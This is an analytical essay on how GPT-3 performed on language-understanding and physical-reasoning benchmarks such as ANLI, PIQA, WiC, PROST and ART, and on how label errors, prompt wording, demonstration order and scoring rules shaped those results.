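ChaosNLI doesn't include ANLI, so the human ceiling on ANLI has to be estimated from other figures. Nie and colleagues report that the checkers agreed with the writer's label 86.1% of the time in R1, 84.6% in R2 and 83.9% in R3, almost the same as the 85.8% for SNLI and 85.2% for MultiNLI. A single crowdworker would therefore probably score around 85% on ANLI.

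A careful reader should do better. Someone who made no mistakes would still lose two or three points to wrong labels and would miss perhaps half of the ambiguous pairs, which make up 3% of the total, for a score of about 96%. That estimate is probably too high, because the linguist who counted the errors was explaining labels already assigned and may have accepted some that a person answering from scratch would not have chosen. A score in the low or middle nineties seems realistic.

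Disputed labels can't account for GPT-3's results on ANLI. Its best score was 40.2%, and about 60% of the labels would have to be wrong for a perfect reader to score that low. Disputed labels matter more for scores near 100%, where they could hide the difference between a very good model and a perfect one. The six models that Madaan and colleagues tested were well short of that, all scoring below 70% on R3.

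PIQA's human score of 94.9% comes from a majority vote, which cancels out individual errors. If three people voted on each question and made their errors independently, each would have to be right only about 86% of the time to produce that score. In practice, people tend to miss the same questions, which makes voting less helpful, so a typical individual in the group probably scored between 86% and 95%. GPT-3's 82.3% on the same questions may therefore be much closer to one person's score than the official gap of 12.6 points suggests.

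Some answers in the key are also disputable. On about 94 of the development questions, the majority of people disagreed with it. Bisk and colleagues looked at the errors and found that some answers marked as mistakes were correct but took a web search to verify. They didn't say how many. They thought it entirely reasonable that systems trained on large web crawls might eventually surpass the human score. Other questions depend on small differences in wording, such as whether to put the filling "onto" or "into" a hard taco shell. The key has "into", though either instruction would probably produce the same taco.

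Recent audits found similar faults in other tests used to evaluate GPT-3. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) documents label errors in fifteen benchmarks, including DROP and SQuAD 2.0. For HellaSwag, Chizhov and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 validation questions, and compared a sample of its judgements with those of human annotators. By the model's judgements, 8.0% of the questions had more than one correct option and 1.1% had a wrong answer key. Yet the published human score on HellaSwag is 95.6%, so when several endings are acceptable, people must often guess correctly which one is in the key. If PIQA has similar questions, some of its 94.9% human score also comes from guessing the intended answer.

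## Hand-written questions and controlled tests of physical reasoning

The best-known examples of GPT-3 getting everyday physics wrong come from two critics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. For *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review, they gave GPT-3 the openings of short stories and printed its continuations. In one story, a dining table is wider than the doorway it has to go through. In GPT-3's continuation, the host removes the door, cuts it in half with a table saw and takes away the top half. This would not widen the doorway, though tipping the table on its side might have worked.

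Unlike PIQA, a story like this one tests whether the model's own advice makes sense. But a few published failures can't show how often GPT-3 failed, and its critics and defenders argued for years about what the examples meant.

### How the critics chose and graded their prompts

Marcus and Davis published their full log as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). It covers 157 runs of about 80 different prompts. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. Marcus and Davis graded 71 continuations as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed, meaning nearly right or barely possible.

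They also called these totals "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult and tested them on AI Dungeon, a text game that used a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt the game handled well and didn't record how many they dropped, so the log can't be used to calculate a failure rate. If the game had behaved exactly like the model Summers-Stay used, almost every run in the log would have failed. Nearly half succeeded, so the result evidently depended a good deal on the version, the settings or luck.

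The grading was also uneven. In one story, a diner without a spoon tries to drink cold soup using eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, but that objection is about manners. In another story, someone has to mail an eight-inch plate in a twelve-inch box. GPT-3 wrote that the box was too small and that the empty space would need a lot of packing material. Marcus and Davis counted this as a success, although it contradicts itself. They did all the grading themselves and had no human continuations for comparison.

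Many of the failures are still real. Given a prompt about a sack of flour soaked by rain, GPT-3 suggested spreading the flour on a tarp in the sun and then using it. Given a prompt about someone stirring lemonade with a cigarette, it wrote that this was a bad idea because the cigarette kept falling on the floor, then described the founding of the Cremation Association of North America.

### Two runs of the same prompt

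Summers-Stay ran most prompts at two settings. At a temperature of zero, GPT-3 always continues with the most probable token. At the other setting, with a temperature of 0.7, it draws tokens at random. A temperature of T changes a token's probability p to

p^(1/T) / (the sum of p^(1/T) over all possible tokens)

If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.7 changes these to about 64% and 36%, so the model still picks the less probable token more than a third of the time. The second setting also excluded the least probable tokens and penalised tokens that had already appeared. This penalty prevents repetition, but it may push a story towards a new subject.

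The log lists 43 runs of 22 prompts under physical reasoning. At a temperature of zero, 12 of 22 runs succeeded, compared with 5 of 21 with random sampling. Of the 21 prompts run at both settings, three succeeded both times, eleven succeeded once and seven failed both times.

The table and cigarette prompts are both in the group of eleven. In the other run of each, GPT-3 wrote that the host would have to take the table apart and that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. Marcus and Davis graded both answers as successes. The article printed only the failures, although it linked to the complete log. The critics' own data therefore support the defenders' complaint about judging the model on a single sample.

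Some failures also had little to do with physics. In five of the 22 failed physical runs, the graders commented that GPT-3 started correctly and went wrong later. In one of these, a sack of potatoes is lying on top of the flour. GPT-3 correctly had the baker move the potatoes, but then wrote that someone had stolen the butter. The graders were more lenient about repeating the prompt, the typical fault at temperature zero, and this may explain part of the difference between the settings.

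The seven prompts that failed twice are better evidence. Two of them require reasoning about size. In one, a belt breaks and the wearer considers using a rubber band, which would be far too short. Both times, GPT-3 wrote that the wearer didn't have one. In the other, a fourth-grader thinks of borrowing his father's trousers, and GPT-3 never mentioned that they wouldn't fit. It wrote once that the father was wearing the only clean pair, and once that he had only black ones.

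GPT-3 was just as consistent on a set of eclipse stories, which the log lists under perception. In each story, an astronaut on the Moon looks towards the Earth during a solar or lunar eclipse, and GPT-3 has to describe the view. It failed all eight runs. In one, it had the astronaut, who was standing on the Moon, see the Moon blocking the Sun. Many people would struggle with these questions too, so they are a poor test of everyday knowledge, but a single unlucky sample doesn't explain eight failures.

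### Prompts that ask for a correct answer

A sensible answer isn't always the most likely continuation of a strange story, an objection that Marcus and Davis expected and discussed using another of their examples. In it, someone with a bad cold pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, can't smell anything and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." The sniffing and the cold suggest accidental poisoning, so a reader might also expect a bad ending.

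The log includes the same story with four different liquids, which is close to a controlled test. At a temperature of zero, the drinker ended up in hospital in the bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant versions, and died only in the grape juice version. The rest of the story evidently affected the ending more than the liquid did. That fits the critics' claim that GPT-3 was following familiar sequences of words, but it also fits the objection that GPT-3 was prompted to write a story rather than make a judgement.

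Marcus and Davis reported that GPT-3 correctly called the mixture safe when a longer prompt explained the task and offered two options, dangerous and safe, but they argued that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. This is a fair objection to relying on the model for advice, but less persuasive as evidence that the model lacked the knowledge, since a model may have knowledge that only some prompts bring out. The correct answer is also weak evidence that the model had the knowledge, because guessing would be right half the time. Running the same prompt with bleach would have been more informative, but the article doesn't report such a test.

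Others tested the objection in 2022, after OpenAI had released newer versions of GPT-3. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander retried a prompt about someone who leaves keys in a pub and goes home. When the prompt was written as a story, the model still got the answer wrong, placing the keys in the narrator's purse. When Alexander asked directly where the keys were if someone left them on a table in a bar, the model correctly said they were on the table.

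The AI researcher Joscha Bach argued that prompts should begin by introducing a system that gives the most correct answer possible. Davis (2022) responded with further runs in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*. One prompt told GPT-3 to answer logically and to point out nonsense. When the user asked for help growing delphiniums, GPT-3 called the question illogical on the grounds that the person asking was having trouble growing delphiniums. Davis also tried the phrase "Let's think step by step", which had raised GPT-3's scores on some reasoning tests. GPT-3 still answered the four eclipse questions wrongly, and in another reply it said that a dead cow would be alive again in nine months at the earliest. Davis described the selection as somewhat cherry-picked for failure, so these runs show that such instructions didn't always help, but not how often they did.

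A separate experiment tested whether GPT-3 could identify nonsensical questions when prompted to. A commenter on the forum LessWrong had reported success with a prompt that asked it to reply "yo be real" to such questions. Davis (2022) suspected that the model was instead separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He added the option "I don't know" and three solved examples, and published every run. GPT-3 sorted the questions better than chance but not reliably. It answered "I don't know" when asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of a driver's licence. When it attempted an answer, it was right five times and wrong twice.

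### Reruns on later versions

*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes how the economist Gary Smith retried several old prompts in March 2022. GPT-3 now suggested serving dinner in the dining room instead of moving the table, and wrote that the cigarette made the lemonade taste even worse. In January it had given four conflicting answers about whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes, but in March it answered twice that it wasn't. When asked whether holding your feet helps you run faster, however, it answered that there was no guarantee but it was worth a try.

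Smith first concluded that OpenAI was paying people to rewrite bad answers by hand, partly because some answers improved overnight. OpenAI denied this, and Smith withdrew the claim. Random sampling can explain at least some of the overnight changes. When a reader asked several times whether to light a campfire with a match or a bat, most of the answers were the match, but one was "either."

However, OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors to produce training data and had fine-tuned GPT-3 on it. Better answers from these later versions therefore don't show that the 2020 model could have given them with the right prompt.

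Astral Codex Ten retried the article's six main failures on a later version and counted 4.5 out of 6 as correct, including the table and the cigarette. Alexander saw this as part of a pattern in which critics point out a model's failures and the next model fixes most of them. But anyone who reruns only failures should expect some successes even from an unchanged model. In the 2020 log, for 8 of the 22 failed physical runs, the same prompt had succeeded at the other setting. The later version's success rate was higher, but six prompts are too few to conclude much.

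Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, avoided this bias by rerunning 80 of their prompts, including those that had succeeded before. They used text-davinci-002, a later version, at a temperature of 0.7. Half of the runs succeeded, compared with 45% in 2020. They found fewer bizarre answers, but some prompts that had succeeded in 2020 now failed. For example, when two of six frogs left a log and three others joined, GPT-3 had correctly counted seven in 2020, but the later version counted five.

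The overall comparison mixes the two settings used in 2020. For the physical prompts, the logs allow a closer one.

| Physical prompts | Success | Flawed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 in 2020, temperature 0 | 12 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-3 in 2020, random sampling | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| text-davinci-002 in 2022, random sampling | 9 | 4 | 9 |

The two rows with random sampling give the like-for-like comparison. All five prompts that succeeded in 2020 succeeded again, and four others also succeeded. This suggests a modest improvement, though the four extra successes could be luck. Compared with the runs at temperature zero, the later version gained three successes and lost six. Davis and Marcus also say they graded strictly in 2022; for example, they failed an otherwise fine answer about soup because it suggested a fork.

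The later version still failed on five of the seven physical prompts that had failed twice in 2020, including both that depend on size. It had the wearer of the broken belt go without one, and it wrote that the father wore the same size as his child.

Marcus accepted that the newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but he wrote in *What does it mean when an AI fails* that there had been "zero qualitative change", because the models still lacked an internal model of the world. He offered to bet that with free access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of physical and causal reasoning within a day. The bet would not have settled the disagreement, because a determined search will find failures in any imperfect model, even one that is improving rapidly. Alexander's argument depends on how often models fail, and measuring that requires questions chosen before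 anyone has seen the models' answers.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) tested it on the 15 prompts from Alexander's post, six from the 2020 article and nine older ones that GPT-2 had failed. GPT-4 answered all 15 correctly. The prompts were famous by then and may have been in its training text. One commenter replied that the published pages mostly contain the wrong continuations, which wouldn't obviously teach a model the right ones, and another reported that GPT-4 did just as well on a couple of reworded examples. Still, a test on 15 published prompts can't measure how well GPT-4 handled new ones.

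### PROST: every object in every position

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built PROST by writing 14 templates and having a program fill in the objects, which produced 18,736 questions with four options each. The templates cover ten concepts: direction, mass, height, circumference and whether objects can stack, roll, break, slide, bounce or be grasped. The questions include which dropped object is most likely to break and which of four objects takes the longest to walk around.

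The design addresses several complaints about the hand-written stories. Every question has a fixed answer, so nobody has to judge whether a continuation is reasonable. The models choose by probability, so there is no random sampling. The program also generates every order of the objects and a reversed version of each question, for example with "least likely to break" instead of "most likely". A model that gets one version right by luck will usually get another wrong.

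The study included GPT-2 and its predecessor, but not GPT-3. Guessing would score 25%. The four sizes of GPT-2 scored between 23.6% and 30.1%, and the largest scored highest. Among all the models tested without fine-tuning, a version of Google's ALBERT had the best score across all ten concepts, at 31.8%.

The order of the objects made a large difference. Averaged over its four sizes, GPT-2 was right 42.0% of the time when the correct object came last in the description, but only 8.1% of the time when it came third. Reversing the question changed the largest GPT-2's accuracy by an average of 30.6 points. A model that understood the scene would do about equally well on both versions.

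These checks rule out lucky wording as the reason for an occasional good score. They don't show that the models lacked the physical knowledge, because a model that nearly always picks an object from the beginning or end of a list would fail regardless of what it knew about fragile objects. UnifiedQA is a version of Google's T5 fine-tuned on reading and science questions, again using only text. At 3 billion parameters, T5 scored 33.8% on breaking and 29.8% on circumference, while UnifiedQA scored 81.4% and 66.9%. Fine-tuning may have taught it some physics, but learning to answer multiple-choice questions probably accounts for much of the gain. On grasping and bouncing, UnifiedQA still scored no better than guessing.

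Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues argued that more text and more parameters would bring only marginal improvements, because people don't learn physical reasoning from text. The scores are weak evidence about GPT-3, however, because it has 112 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, and large gains on arithmetic had also appeared only in OpenAI's bigger models.

The study found a reason to be careful with PIQA scores. Training the 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA further on PIQA lowered its PROST score. The researchers suspected that the model was learning PIQA's format and vocabulary more than any physics the two tests share. The switch from four options to two may also have contributed.

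The PROST paper calls its questions trivial for people but reports no human score on them. Nine people checked only the underlying facts. They agreed completely on the order of objects by size or weight, and 94.6% of the time on which objects break, roll and so on. The questions are also less varied than their number suggests, because thousands of them are the same few sentences with the objects rearranged.

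### ART: yes-or-no questions with human scores

In *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data*, Collier, Liu and Shareghi (2022) compared versions of GPT-3 with people on a test called ART. They wrote 320 yes-or-no questions, 20 for each of 16 relations such as size, cause and containment. They also wrote 48 analogy questions, and they removed candidates that appeared on the web with their answers. Unlike Marcus and Davis, they didn't use any model's errors to choose the questions.

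Sixty-one native English speakers in the UK, all with at least a master's degree, answered the whole set. For each relation, the researchers calculated the range containing 95% of people's scores. They gave the GPT-3 models no demonstrations and took their answers from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", a format close to that of the cheese question.

On the 320 questions, people averaged 260.5 correct answers, and 95% scored between 231 and 285. Guessing would average 160. The three smaller GPT-3 models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, scored between 168 and 177. The 175-billion-parameter text-davinci-002, the version Davis and Marcus had used for their rerun, scored 221. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had also trained on human ratings of its answers, scored 250. The test did not include the original 2020 model.

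The results varied widely between relations. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 20.

| Relation | Example | 95% of people | text-davinci-002 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of size | Is a country longer than a town? | 17–20 | 11 | 13 |
| Order of intensity | Is coal shinier than aluminium foil? | 16–20 | 12 | 19 |
| Necessary quality | Must a rope be bendy? | 13–18 | 11 | 18 |
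| Containment | Can a credit card be contained in a wool fibre? | 15–20 | 13 | 15 |
| Capability | Can a helmet be driven? | 13–19 | 17 | 15 |
| Cause and effect | Will a snowflake cause a flood? | 15–20 | 18 | 19 |

With 20 questions per relation, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of 2.2, so small differences could easily be chance. The gap on size was much larger. People found these questions among the easiest and averaged 18.8, while text-davinci-002 scored about as well as guessing. The same version had also failed the stories about the rubber band and the father's trousers. Together with the ART result, these failures are good evidence that it was poor at comparing sizes, though two anecdotes alone could easily be accidents. ChatGPT scored only slightly better, at 13, but starting the question with "In terms of order of size" raised its score to 16.

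Text-davinci-002 answered 18 out of 20 questions about cause and effect correctly, scoring as well as people did. To test whether it was only recognising words that belong together, Collier and colleagues swapped the two things in each question. "Does a missing wheel stop a car from running?" became "Does a car stop a missing wheel from running?", and the model said yes to both. GPT-3 failed 70% of the time on reversed questions and ChatGPT 50%, so text-davinci-002's original score overstates how well it understood causes. The model's answers on size, containment and five other relations remained accurate when the researchers reversed the questions.

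## Experiments on the prompt: was the failure the model's or the test's?

GPT-3's lowest score in 2020 was on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, the right answer is no for "The French doors admit onto the yard" and "He admitted his errors", because "admit" has a different meaning in each. Yes and no are equally common answers among the 638 development questions, yet all eight of OpenAI's models scored 0.0% without demonstrations.

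Misunderstanding words can't explain a score so far below guessing. The prompt ended with "answer:" and the correct answer was "yes" or "no". The scoring probably counted only exact matches, and the models probably continued with something else, such as a line break or a full sentence. OpenAI's team didn't explain the zeros. The entailment test CB shows a milder form of the problem: without demonstrations, the smallest model also scored 0.0% and five others scored below 30%, although guessing among three labels gives 33%.

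One demonstration brought all eight models to between 48.6% and 50.3% on WiC, evidently by conveying only the answer format. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 55.3% on the development set, 2.7 standard errors above guessing, but the 350-million-parameter model scored 55.0%, so GPT-3's size hardly mattered. On the test set, GPT-3 scored 49.4%. The team had tried several phrasings, and none worked well.

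### Asking for the meanings first

WiC was one of the tasks on which nostalgebraist thought scores had levelled off. Another commenter replied that a user had already closed half the gap by rewriting the prompt, presumably referring to a run on the whole development set on 1 August 2020.

The prompts in that run never included the WiC question itself. The first gave GPT-3 the first sentence and a statement to complete with a synonym for the target word. The second did the same for the second sentence, with the first answer still included. The last left out both sentences, attributed the two synonyms to two people, and had GPT-3 answer whether they were basically saying the same thing. For "play" in a speech that didn't play well with the public and in "Play football", GPT-3 gave "perform" and "compete", then correctly answered no. It got "end" wrong, giving "conclusion" both times, while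 the answer key treats an inglorious end and an exciting end as different senses.

GPT-3 got 442 of the 638 questions right, or 69.3%, nearly ten standard errors above guessing. It was right on 71% of the pairs with the same meaning and 67% of the others, so it wasn't just favouring one answer. The best fine-tuned system scored 76.1% on the test set. By that measure, the new prompt closed about three quarters of the gap between guessing and fine-tuning, more than was claimed in the comment. The prompt used eight labelled comparisons for nouns and eight for verbs, fewer than OpenAI had used.

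Notes in the code record 67.2% for what was probably an earlier version of the prompt, so the prompt's author seems to have adjusted it using the same questions that produced the final score. There is no test-set result. Choosing the best of a few versions might add two or three points, but it would not add nineteen.

Brockman (2023) found a smaller effect in *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do*, a later rerun of WiC for OthersideAI, which makes a writing assistant. Davinci was OpenAI's name for the 175-billion-parameter model. This time a single prompt contained ten worked examples, each stating both meanings before the verdict. The original GPT-3 scored 60% when the examples were plain text, 57% when they were in JSON, a data format, and 55% when they imitated program code. Without examples it scored 47%. The 60% score is five standard errors above guessing, which confirms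 that GPT-3 had some ability on this task. The 2020 run may have done better because its last step compared only two short phrases, but the prompts differ in too many ways to be sure.

The rerun also shows how much the layout can matter. With the same examples, the later version text-davinci-002 scored 39% in plain text and 65% in code. Guessing would score about 50% on a test with two equally common answers, so the 39% probably reflects output that didn't fit the expected pattern rather than a failure to understand. According to OthersideAI's *Re-Running Word in Context* (2023), GPT-4 scored 74% or 75% in all three formats. Hayashi (2024), in *Reassessing Semantic Knowledge Encoded in Large Language Models through the Word-in-Context Task*, also had models write out the meanings first, by asking GPT-3 and GPT-4 to describe how the two uses of the word differ.

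### Twenty ways to ask a question

Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022) wrote twenty prompts that put the direct question to GPT-3 on WiC, and none was clearly better than guessing. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* tested each prompt on 500 questions. Some prompts included several demonstrations, one quoted a long description of the dataset, and one first asked what 2 plus 2 equals. Accuracy ranged from 44.0% to 52.0% and averaged 48.9%, presumably for the 175-billion-parameter model. The standard error for each prompt was 2.2 points.

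All twenty prompts asked for an immediate answer. Together with the 69.3% result, this suggests that GPT-3 struggled on WiC because it needed to write down the two meanings before comparing them, not because of how the question was phrased.

The same study's results are more troubling for COPA, a test of choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event. Accuracy ranged from 49.6% to 78.2%, and fifteen of the twenty prompts scored 54% or less. OpenAI had reported 91.0% without any demonstrations. The gap of up to 41 points is probably due to the form of the answer. Sorensen and colleagues listed both alternatives and had GPT-3 produce the number of the better one, while OpenAI compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to each alternative as a continuation of the premise. The two teams also used different questions from the dataset, but that can't explain so large a gap.

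GPT-3 could score near chance when it had to name an option, yet do very well on the same kind of question when it only had to continue a text. OpenAI used the more favourable format for PIQA, presenting the solutions as continuations, but required GPT-3 to produce a label on ANLI. This is a good reason to suspect that the ANLI scores understate its ability.

### The order of the demonstrations

Reordering the examples in a prompt can change a score as much as rewording the question. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) kept the examples fixed and varied only their order. Some orders gave close to the best known accuracy, while others were no more accurate than random guessing. This happened at every model size, including the largest, and with different sets of examples. An order that worked well for one model did not transfer to another.

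Zhao, Wallace and colleagues reported a similar case the same year in *Calibrate Before Use*. On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, a GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 93.4% when they changed the order of the four examples in the prompt.

One could find a good order by trying many on labelled questions, but then the test would no longer measure what a model can do with a handful of labels. Lu and colleagues instead had the model write its own unlabelled practice questions. To choose an order, they used the entropy of the answers each one produced on these questions, which measures how spread out the answers are.

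*Order Matters* (2025) compares the effect of choosing different examples with the effect of reordering them. It finds that order is still significant and that it is hard to find an order that works well in every case.

The order of the demonstrations doesn't explain GPT-3's ANLI scores well, however. OpenAI drew new demonstrations for each question, so the scores average over about 3,200 selections and orders. If bad orders left GPT-3 at chance (33.3%) and good ones lifted it to 60%, its 34.0% on the second round (R2) would mean that fewer than 3% of the orders were good. The same calculation gives 13% for R1 and 26% for R3. A carefully chosen order might therefore have helped on R3, but there is little sign that good orders existed for R2.

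### Correcting a bias towards one label

Zhao and colleagues traced much of this instability to a preference for certain answers regardless of the question. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent among the demonstrations, labels that came near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in ordinary text. To measure this preference, they kept the demonstrations and replaced the question with a placeholder such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give every label the same probability. They then divided each label's probability on the real question by its probability on the placeholder.

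An invented entailment item shows the effect. The premise is "Maria froze the soup at noon", and the hypothesis is "Maria likes soup". The right label is "Neither", since people also freeze soup they don't like.

| All figures invented | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on the item | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Probability on "N/A" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Ratio | 0.92 | 0.83 | 2.00 |
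| Ratio as a share of the total | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Before the correction, the model answers "True". But it leans towards "True" even when the prompt contains nothing to judge. Compared with that baseline, the item makes "True" slightly less probable and "Neither" twice as probable, so after the correction the model answers "Neither".

The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points across the tests and models that Zhao and colleagues tried. On the two entailment tests, GPT-3's accuracy with four demonstrations rose by about 15 points on CB but by less than two on RTE.

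Dividing by the bias can't supply knowledge the model lacks. If the probabilities on the soup item had been 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, every ratio would be 1 and the correction would have nothing to work with. The measure that Sorensen and colleagues used to choose among prompts rests on a related idea. It is the mutual information between question and answer:

mutual information = entropy of the average answer distribution − average entropy of the individual distributions

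If a prompt makes a model answer "True" with a probability of 90% whatever the question, the mutual information between question and answer is zero. Choosing the prompt with the highest mutual information closed 90% of the gap between GPT-3's accuracy with the average prompt and with the best one, averaged over eight datasets, and required no labels. On WiC the highest value was only 0.036, compared with a maximum of 0.69 (using natural logarithms) for two equally common answers, so GPT-3's direct answers barely depended on the sentences.

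For ANLI, OpenAI published accuracies but no probabilities, so the bias may have masked some ability. If GPT-3 nearly always answered "True", it would score about 33% even if its probabilities shifted in the right direction on every item. The correction would show whether this happened, and it needs only the stored probabilities and one extra prompt for each set of demonstrations. No published ANLI result for the original GPT-3 seems to include the correction.

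A narrower bias, against answering "Neither", would matter less. GPT-3's results on CB suggested that it failed to recognise "Neither". If it never gave that answer on ANLI, all its correct answers came from the other two thirds of the questions. Its accuracy on those would be 55% in R1, 51% in R2 and 60% in R3, compared with 50% for guessing between "True" and "False". So even on this assumption, GPT-3 could hardly tell entailment from contradiction in the first two rounds.

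### Competing wordings and the scoring rule

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a similar remedy for competition between wordings, using a ratio like OpenAI's on ARC but with a generic phrase suited to the task. In their experiments, this usually beat both plain probabilities and the method of Zhao and colleagues across GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes.

On ANLI, the two corrections do nearly the same thing. "True" may lose probability to "Yes" or "Correct", but it does so on almost every item, so dividing its probability by the probability it gets on an empty item removes most of the effect. On PIQA, competition for probability should matter only where the solutions differ by an unusual word.

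Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Learn Commonsense Knowledge?*, measured how much such choices affect scores on PIQA and three other tests. They tested a DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters, without demonstrations, and varied the scoring rule, the layout of the prompt, and whether the score covered the question as well as the answer. The table also shows how often the model chose correctly when given only the answer options.

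| Test | Guessing (%) | Options only (%) | Worst set-up (%) | Best set-up (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 51.9 | 50.8 | 70.5 |
| PIQA | 50 | 71.6 | 62.5 | 78.7 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 33 | 36.2 | 43.9 | 48.5 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 50.6 | 59.7 | 62.0 |

The same model, with the same knowledge of physics, could thus score 62.5% or 78.7% on PIQA depending on how it was tested. The scoring rule made the largest difference. Li and colleagues changed one kind of choice at a time instead of trying every combination, so the full range may be wider.

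On most of the tests, including PIQA, the best scoring rule was the average log-probability per token, which OpenAI had already used for GPT-3. A rule that corrects for the probability of the options themselves, much like the one Holtzman and colleagues proposed, did worse, so there is little reason to think a different rule would have brought GPT-3 closer to the human score on PIQA.

The options-only column raises the opposite worry. Without seeing the goal, the model still chose the right PIQA solution 71.6% of the time, keeping three quarters of its lead over guessing. Li and colleagues attribute this to surface cues in the wording. That explanation is probably too harsh for PIQA, because some wrong solutions are physically impossible whatever the goal is. Recognising that pushing on a squeezed bottle doesn't create suction takes knowledge of bottles, even when the goal of separating an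 egg is hidden. Other questions, such as whether to use a tin can or a trash bag, can't be answered fairly without the goal.

Including the goal helped larger models more, adding 1.8 points at 44 million parameters and 7.1 at 7 billion. But the score without the goal also rose, from 62.7% to 71.6%, and Li and colleagues warn against treating all of the improvement on PIQA as a gain in common sense. OpenAI did not report GPT-3's score on the solutions alone, which would show how much of its 82.3% on the development set depended on connecting a solution with its purpose.

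### Do demonstrations teach a task or identify it?

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" leaves open whether GPT-3 learns tasks from the demonstrations in the prompt or only recognises tasks it learned in training, and suggests the answer may vary from task to task. The ability to translate, for example, had to come from the training text.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones. Across twelve models, including GPT-3, accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tests usually fell by no more than five points. This suggests that the models relied little on the demonstrations to learn which label belongs to which kind of text. The demonstrations still helped by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout.

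Random labels are a weak test, because on a task with three labels a third of them are correct by chance. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) used a stronger one, reversing the labels so that positive reviews in the prompt were marked negative and negative reviews positive. Small models mostly kept using the labels in their normal sense. Large models followed the reversed labels often enough to score below chance against the original labels. Fine-tuning on instructions made models rely more on the labels' usual meaning.

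Pan, Gao and colleagues separated the two abilities the same year in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. In one condition the labels were random, so the model could only recognise the task. In another, arbitrary symbols replaced the label words, so the model had to learn from the examples what each symbol meant. Learning from the examples improved with larger models and more demonstrations, but performance from recognition alone did not.

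Both processes therefore occur, and how much a model learns depends on its size and the task. WiC is almost purely a case of recognition. The first demonstration taught GPT-3 the answer format, but it still scored at chance on the test set after 31 more. On PIQA, demonstrations added little. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 7-billion-parameter model, which gained only 0.4 points from ten demonstrations.

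R3 of ANLI is the interesting case because demonstrations raised GPT-3's score there by 5.7 points. Random labels should remove most of that gain if the examples taught GPT-3 something about how premise and hypothesis relate, but leave most of it if they only showed what kind of answer to give. With 1,200 questions, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about two points, so a firm answer would require several randomly drawn sets of demonstrations. No one seems to have published this experiment with GPT-3 on ANLI.

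### How much a better prompt could have added on ANLI

OpenAI's results are evidence that the answer format didn't cause most of the ANLI shortfall. The CB prompt uses the same three labels in nearly the same words. Demonstrations raised GPT-3's accuracy on CB from 46.4% to 82.1%, so it could learn to use this format. On R2 of ANLI, it stayed at chance with similar demonstrations. CB is small and its passages are shorter, but sampling error can't account for a difference that large.

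An experiment with a smaller model supports the same conclusion. In *Ask Me Anything*, published in 2022, Arora, Narayan and colleagues had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, turn each statement into an ordinary question and then answer it from the passage. They repeated this with several differently worded prompts and combined the answers. On CB, an entailment test, GPT-J rose from 25% with a standard few-shot prompt to about 84%, slightly above GPT-3. On the three rounds of ANLI, also an entailment test, it gained only four to seven points and reached 38% to 41%.

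GPT-3 would therefore probably also have gained several points on ANLI from a multi-step prompt, and as the larger model it might have reached the middle forties. That would be close to the fine-tuned record of 48.3% on R3, but most of the shortfall would remain, since it would still be nearly 30 points below the record of 73.8% on R1 and about 40 below what a single crowdworker would probably score. On PIQA, the prompt and scoring explain little of the gap to the human score, because OpenAI already used a favourable format and the best of the scoring rules that Li and colleagues tried.

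The estimate for ANLI depends on a model 29 times smaller than GPT-3. A direct test would have GPT-3 write down what the premise implies about the hypothesis before choosing a label, the approach that worked on WiC. Brockman named ANLI as a task to try next, but nobody seems to have published such a run with the original model. OpenAI withdrew that model from public access in January 2024, so outside researchers can no longer do the experiment.

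## Explanations offered for the shortfalls, and tests of them

Brown and colleagues offered three possible causes for GPT-3's weak results: the model reads text in one direction only, its training gives every token the same weight, and it has no experience of the physical world. They tested none of these. Later work has shown that reading in one direction lowers accuracy, though probably not enough to explain scores near chance on ANLI. There is less evidence on the training objective and physical experience.

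### Reading in one direction

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer updates that list using attention, a calculation that mixes in information from other tokens. In GPT-3, this information comes only from earlier tokens, because the model learns by predicting the next token and must not have access to it in advance. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT learn by filling in hidden words. They are bidirectional, so each token's list can include information from the text on both sides of it.

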